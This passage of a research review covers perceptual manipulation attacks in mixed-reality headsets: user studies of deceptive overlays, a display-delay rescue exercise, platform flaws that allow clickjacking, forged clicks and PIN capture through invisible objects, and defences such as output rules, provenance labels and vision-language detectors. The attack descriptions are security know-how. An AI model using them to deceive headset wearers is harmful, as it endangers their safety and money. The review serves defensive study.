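The results give little support to Wang and colleagues' claim that the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect. The shopping and navigation attacks received higher ratings for plausibility and usability than the other two. But their success rates were 85–88%, compared with 85% for both the block copies and the disguised bin, a difference of at most one person. If every touch of a copied block counts as a success, the block attack was the most successful. Most people also detected the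 obstacles. The ratings better support the conclusion that an attack need not make an app unpleasant to use.

### Why nobody blamed an attacker

No participant in Wang and colleagues' experiment first explained the odd events as an attack. For the advertisements, the paper lists seven people who blamed a bug, seven who thought they were part of the experiment, and one who suspected a sponsor's hidden joke. Another thought the app was free and paid for by advertising. This was close to the truth, because the attacker's supposed motive was advertising revenue, but the participant didn't suspect that the advertisements were illegitimate.

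Wang and colleagues conclude that users "lack an adversarial mental model for MR", meaning that they don't think of the headset as something an attacker could use against them. But participants in Lebeck and colleagues' study readily thought of such attacks when asked, so users may instead be able to imagine attacks but not think of them at the right moment. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said they'd had no idea MR could pose security risks, so both explanations may be true of different people.

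The objection from 2023 also applies to this conclusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cover story may have encouraged innocent explanations. Their interview script then listed a system issue, the app's logic, the environment and misperception as possible causes of odd moments, but not an attacker. Participants could still have named one, but the question did not prompt them to.

The lack of an attack-free condition matters less for these explanations than for behaviour. Most people would presumably notice an undisguised bin on a desk. Wang and colleagues' assumption that people would split about evenly between otherwise identical products is less reasonable, because one cost more and most people would probably have chosen the cheaper one without the overlays. The overlays may therefore have had a larger effect than the assumed baseline implies, but measuring it would have required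 a control group.

### A delayed display in a rescue exercise

An attacker can also interfere with the timing of what people see. *CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for testing such attacks during a search-and-rescue exercise. Twenty-two people worked in pairs to find virtual hostages on five virtual floors while avoiding fires and fighting off adversaries. The software delayed the display by 0, 17, 62, 9 and 25 milliseconds on successive floors.

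Teams rescued the largest share of hostages with delays of 25 and 62 milliseconds. They made their first rescue sooner on the floors with delays of 9, 25 and 62 milliseconds than on the floor without a delay, and reported slightly more trust in the system. Zhu and colleagues suggest that teams compensated for the delays by starting rescues earlier.

Practice is at least as good an explanation. People did better and trusted the system more on the last three floors they visited. Rescues averaged 56 and 62 seconds on the first two floors and 35 to 40 seconds on the last three, even though one of those had a shorter delay than the second floor. Zhu and colleagues argue that familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the differences were statistically significant and people changed their behaviour. But growing familiarity could produce both. Every team experienced the delays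 in the same order, so the analysis can't separate the effect of delay from that of practice.

The paper does not report whether anyone noticed the delays or suspected interference. Its results could mean that people resisted the attack, failed to notice it, or improved at the game enough to offset the delays.

### Which step fails, and when compliance is sensible

People usually noticed something odd during the visible attacks, though an invisible barrier or a demanding task could prevent this. Whether they recognized the attack depended heavily on its content. Most people failed to recognize it with the copied blocks, as did about a third with the sounds, but few failed with the virtual obstacles.

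Participants most consistently failed to suspect an attacker, but because of the cover stories, we can't tell how often people would fail to suspect one in ordinary use. Sajid and colleagues' participants couldn't reliably identify attacks even when they expected them. The evidence that people can fail to resist an attack after recognizing it is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what they thought the researchers were doing. P18 knew that the red box was virtual and clicked anyway, and people who realized the flowers were a trick still couldn't find the bin.

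Walking round a virtual table, by contrast, may simply be prudent. In a passthrough headset, a virtual table can completely cover a real object, so even a person who is certain that the table is virtual can't be certain that the floor behind it is clear. If walking into a real table would be 100 times as bad as taking a few extra steps, a detour is worthwhile when there is more than a 1% chance that something solid is in the way.

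The attacker has still changed the person's path, and whether the detour is worth taking depends on where it leads. On a pavement, a virtual stack of boxes could send a cautious pedestrian into the road. Wang and colleagues cleared their walking area of real hazards and had a researcher accompany each participant, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would still go round the boxes if the detour were dangerous.

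## Who should prevent the deception, and how

Three parties could protect a driver from a false stop signal: the driver, the app's developer, and the maker of the platform (the headset's operating system and development tools). Roesner's group argues that the platform should provide much of this protection.

Code that the wearer has no reason to trust can put content in their view, and such content changes what people do, as the wrong clicks in 2023 showed. People seldom suspect an attack, and some act on virtual content even when they recognise it, so wearers can't be relied on to protect themselves. The app's developer may be no more reliable, because the app may be hostile or contain somebody else's hostile code. That leaves the platform, which assembles the final picture, to prevent the deception.

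The claims about people come from small experiments that used cover stories, so nobody knows how large these effects would be in ordinary life. The claim about software is easier to check.

### How untrusted code reaches the wearer's view

An app can draw a false object without breaking into anything. Wang and colleagues built all four of their attacks with the Vision Pro's standard drawing functions and without access to raw camera images. The app only needed the positions of surfaces and objects so it could place virtual content among them, as legitimate apps do.

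The attacker does not have to be the app's developer, because many apps contain third-party code, such as advertising libraries. Wang and colleagues describe a library that requests spatial data to map how people use an app, while hidden code inside it adds deceptive objects. They did not build the whole attack, and they lined up their virtual toy blocks with the real scene by hand.

Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *When the User Is Inside the User Interface*, tested how well platforms protect one piece of code from another within the same app. They examined three properties:

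- **Same space:** if two virtual objects occupy the same spot, which one does the user see, and which one receives the click?
- **Invisibility:** can an object that nobody can see still receive clicks or affect other objects?
- **Synthetic input:** can software simulate a user's click, and can the object that receives it tell the difference?

On Apple's ARKit, when two cubes were in the same place, the user saw the second cube but clicks went to the first. Microsoft's HoloLens did the reverse. All five platforms let invisible objects receive clicks, and none let an app tell a real click from a simulated one. The researchers used these behaviours to build five attacks.

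| Attack | What the hostile code does | Built on | Platforms that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickjacking | Places bait over an advert, so that clicking the bait activates the advert | ARKit | 3 of 5, one of them unreliably |
| Blocked input | Encloses an object, or the user, in an invisible box that absorbs clicks | HoloLens | 5 of 5 |
| Forged input | Simulates clicks on an advert outside the user's view | ARCore (Google) | 5 of 5 |
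| Object in the middle | Captures a PIN through an invisible layer over a keypad, then passes it on | Oculus (Meta) | 5 of 5 |
| Object erasure | Uses an invisible object to make a virtual object behind it disappear | WebXR (browsers) | 1 of 5 |

Every platform therefore allowed at least three of the attacks. The team built each attack on one platform and used its tests of the three properties to work out where else the attack would succeed. Only two of the five set-ups used headsets, a HoloLens 2 and a Quest 2. ARKit and ARCore ran on phones, and WebXR ran in the Chrome browser.

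These results only partly support the claim about untrusted code. The attacks interfere with virtual objects and clicks, and the researchers deliberately excluded attacks on a person's view of the physical world. They do show, however, that third-party code can place objects among the main app's, with no barrier like the one that separates an embedded advert from the rest of a web page. A library that can do this could also draw a false traffic signal.

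Banning the features would break legitimate apps. Games use simulated input to work out what a shot has hit, and medical training apps make virtual objects transparent so that surgeons can see past them.

No victim of a perceptual manipulation attack is known yet. Neither the 2024 study nor Wang and colleagues report an attack outside research, and in 2025 Cheng still wrote of adversaries "once they manifest". Cheng and colleagues conceded in 2024 that current systems might not need protection from the attacks they built, because most ran only one party's software at a time. But they argued that early design decisions often persist after the threats have changed. That is a good reason to build protection into new platforms, though a weaker reason to accept a defence that makes today's apps much worse.

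### Rules about where content may appear

*Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) describes Arya, a prototype platform built by Roesner's group that treats every app as untrusted. Sensors and recognition software identify things such as cars and people. When an app tries to display something, Arya checks the request against a set of rules and, if necessary, changes the content before it reaches the display.

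Each rule pairs a condition with an action. For instance, if a virtual object blocks a real person, Arya can make the object partly transparent. Another rule stops apps on a car's AR windscreen from covering road signs or pedestrians while the car is moving. The team adapted its rules from existing guidance, including a guideline that real trees should not block road signs and Microsoft's warning to HoloLens developers against covering too much of the user's view. The HoloLens did not enforce Microsoft's warning.

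Arya prevented the unwanted behaviour in the team's case studies, and Lebeck and colleagues judged the effect on performance acceptable even though they had not optimised the prototype. They ran these tests in scenes simulated in a game engine, which can supply the exact position of every pedestrian. On a real street, the rule would protect only the pedestrians that the recognition software detected in time.

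Arya's rules control when and where content appears, but not what it depicts. They could stop the driving app from covering a real traffic light, but the app could still draw a false one on an empty pole. Wang and colleagues point out that their attacks exploit this gap. A stricter rule against covering any real object would have exposed the disguised rubbish bin, but also disabled most of what makes MR useful, including honest labels on products.

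Making virtual objects partly transparent may also fail to prevent deception. The false green box in 2023 was already partly transparent, yet most participants clicked. A partly transparent object does not hide the real object behind it, but it can still prompt a user to act. Because Arya handles only visual content, it would not have blocked the sounds that disrupted the memory task.

### Showing people what is virtual

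If the platform can't judge what content means, it could at least show people where the content came from. The 2023 paper recommended trusted indicators of origin, because headsets display an app's own content and third-party content in much the same way. Wang and colleagues want the platform to record each object's provenance, marking it as part of the physical scene or the product of an app. They would also limit which objects each library may alter.

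Such labels would probably have helped with the copied toy blocks, but they would have done less for the people who walked around obstacles they already knew were virtual. With the rubbish bin, labelling only the flowers might even have backfired by encouraging more people to dismiss the whole flowerpot as virtual. The headset would have had to show that there was a real object underneath.

A driver whose app is supposed to add virtual signals needs to know whether a signal came from the driving app or from an advertising library inside it, so a label that reads only "virtual" is little help. The platform can't reliably distinguish the two sources while both run as one program with the same permissions. Identifying the source therefore depends on separating third-party code from the main app, as browsers do with embedded pages. Cheng and colleagues recommend this separation but expect it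 to be difficult in three dimensions, where objects from different sources are mixed together and which one is in front depends on where the viewer stands.

Permanent labels also spoil the illusion people want from a game. Wang and colleagues suggest clear markings for work and looser ones for entertainment, a distinction that 18 of their 26 participants supported.

Another way to reveal what is virtual is to remove all of it briefly. The 2023 paper proposed a reliable way to exit MR, like control-alt-delete on a PC, that would verifiably switch off all virtual output. Wang and colleagues proposed a similar mode that bypasses everything apps have drawn. In that mode, anyone who wondered whether a virtual obstacle hid a real one could have checked the plain camera view.

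An exit to the unaltered view helps only people who think to use it and have time. The false green box led people to click wrongly during the two seconds it was visible, and a driver who brakes by reflex will not inspect the scene first. The platform must also control the exit, since a hostile app could otherwise display a fake "unaltered" view.

### Helping people at the moment of action

The 2023 paper also suggested a focus mode, in which the headset would show less information or move unrelated content out of view when the wearer is concentrating hard. This would probably have silenced the ringtone in the memory task. It might have done nothing in the card-counting task, because participants were trying to watch the same cards that distracted them, and a headset that prioritized the cards would have kept them in place. In a car, a crude focus mode could suppress a real collision warning.

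Because two participants tried to swat away the false green box, the paper proposes that a headset might use the gesture as a clue to detect manipulative content. Deleting whatever people swat would go beyond this proposal. Swatting comes too late to prevent the first reaction, and people may also swat at a legitimate notification that annoys them.

The researchers also wondered whether periodic exposure to harmless attacks could "inoculate" people, since some participants coped better as the experiment went on. But one participant, P18, learned a false rule from earlier boxes that led to a mistake. Participants also became slower on levels without an attack, so training would have to improve people's judgement without making them hesitate when there is no attack.

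The team tested none of its 2023 proposals. It did advise participants to watch their surroundings, which was a rough trial of a related idea, but the advice made little visible difference. The paper recommends repeating the experiment with defences in place. To test a focus mode, researchers would give all participants the same tasks and attacks, turn the mode on for only some of them, and compare wrong clicks, delays and memory failures between the two groups.

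Wang and colleagues suggest that the operating system interrupt consequential actions with a check, much as phones ask before an app can use the camera. A compromised app can't be trusted to run the check itself. This could work well for an online purchase or a click on an advert, which has to pass through the headset. It can't stop a user from stepping into the road or putting down the wrong cup, so for physical actions they suggest cues instead, such as a shimmer on virtual content near a walking hazard. None of their countermeasures has been tested.

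They also recommend teaching people that MR can be used for attacks, and compare this to early training about phishing emails. They don't expect education to be enough by itself, which seems right given how poorly Sajid and colleagues' forewarned participants identified attacks.

### Software that judges meaning

A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, might catch the false signal on the empty pole. In *ViDDAR*, Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025) use such models to find virtual content that blocks important things or distorts information about them. They explain that distorted information is hard to detect because the distortion depends on what the scene means, and the virtual and real objects may not even overlap. Arya leaves open how to detect this kind of distortion.

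Slow detection is a serious obstacle. Wang and colleagues put the delay of one vision-language detector at about 9.6 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 130 metres. In the 2023 experiment, a warning would have arrived more than seven seconds after the virtual boxes disappeared. The delay matters less for a misleading price label or a disguised bin, which stays in view while the person decides what to do.

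In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 312 videos recorded with a Meta Quest 3. Each video lasted 5 to 15 seconds and came from one of five simulated apps, for indoor navigation, outdoor navigation, safety inspection, a smart apartment and shopping. Half of the videos contained two virtual items that contradicted each other, such as the text "Restroom is on the right" and an arrow pointing left.

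The models handled the contradictions reasonably well but could still improve, and Xiu and colleagues found it hard to combine accuracy with speed. They published these results in April 2026, and newer models may already do better. Even a perfect score would not mean that a model catches every attack, because the benchmark counts a scene as an attack only if at least two *virtual* items conflict. It would class a single false virtual traffic signal as harmless, even if the signal contradicted a real sign beside it.

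False alarms would be a greater problem in daily use than in the benchmark, where half of the scenes contain a contradiction. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains a contradiction, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds of scene. In a thousand scenes it would raise about 100 false alarms and, most likely, one correct alarm, so people would soon learn to ignore it.

Xiu and colleagues' detector is an ordinary app that receives the same picture the wearer sees, so it can't identify which software drew each part. A platform with good provenance records could check only content from unfamiliar sources, which would reduce false alarms and computing time. Privacy would still be a problem if the detector sent the wearer's view to a cloud service. Cheng recommends that AI features in glasses process sensitive data on the device or let people choose whether to share it.

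### Misleading overlays without an attacker

AI models can also generate the overlays. In the closing chapter of the 2025 dissertation, which Roesner and Kohno supervised, Cheng notes that prototype glasses from Google and Meta already use AI to tailor information to the wearer's situation. Cheng warns that such overlays could "inadvertently manipulate user perception and decision-making" in ways similar to the 2023 attacks. An assistant that misreads a traffic light and highlights it in green would put a driver in the same danger as an attacker's false signal.

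Several defences are weaker when the error comes from an assistant that the driver chose. Separating third-party code does not help, and an accurate label of origin may even make the mistake more persuasive, because the driver trusts the assistant. Arya's rules would still apply, because they treat hostile and faulty apps alike, but they would not catch a wrong label in a permitted place. An exit to the plain view would still work if the driver had a reason to use it.

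Cheng proposes using the 2023 method to test how AI-generated content affects people's performance. In its simplest form, participants would do a task wearing the headset with no overlay, then repeat it with the AI's overlay. The researchers would compare errors and reaction times, show participants real events that the overlay might cause them to miss, and ask them afterwards what they had believed.

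That comparison would mix the help from correct overlays, the harm from wrong ones, and the interruption any overlay causes. A better test would also include some overlays known to be correct, some known to be wrong and some irrelevant, in an order that varied between participants. If irrelevant overlays slowed people as much as wrong ones, the remedy would be to show fewer overlays. The AI's accuracy would matter more if wrong overlays led people to the specific mistakes they suggested.

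Whether the overlay is worth having then depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that people misjudge a crossing 4% of the time without help, 1% with a correct overlay and 70% with a wrong one. If a fraction e of the overlays are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.01(1 − e) + 0.70e, which exceeds 4% once e is greater than about 4.3%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would therefore cause more errors than it prevented.

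The 70% probably depends on the AI's accuracy. Anspach's participants learned to ignore labels that were wrong every time, whereas P18 began to trust the virtual boxes after a single helpful one. People may be more likely to follow an assistant's rare mistake because it is usually right. A test would therefore need enough correct overlays for participants to start relying on them before the first error. The eight short levels of the 2023 reaction task could hardly provide that many. The test should also record how often people check the real scene, because Wang and colleagues expect that people who leave verification to an AI assistant may lose the motivation to check for themselves.
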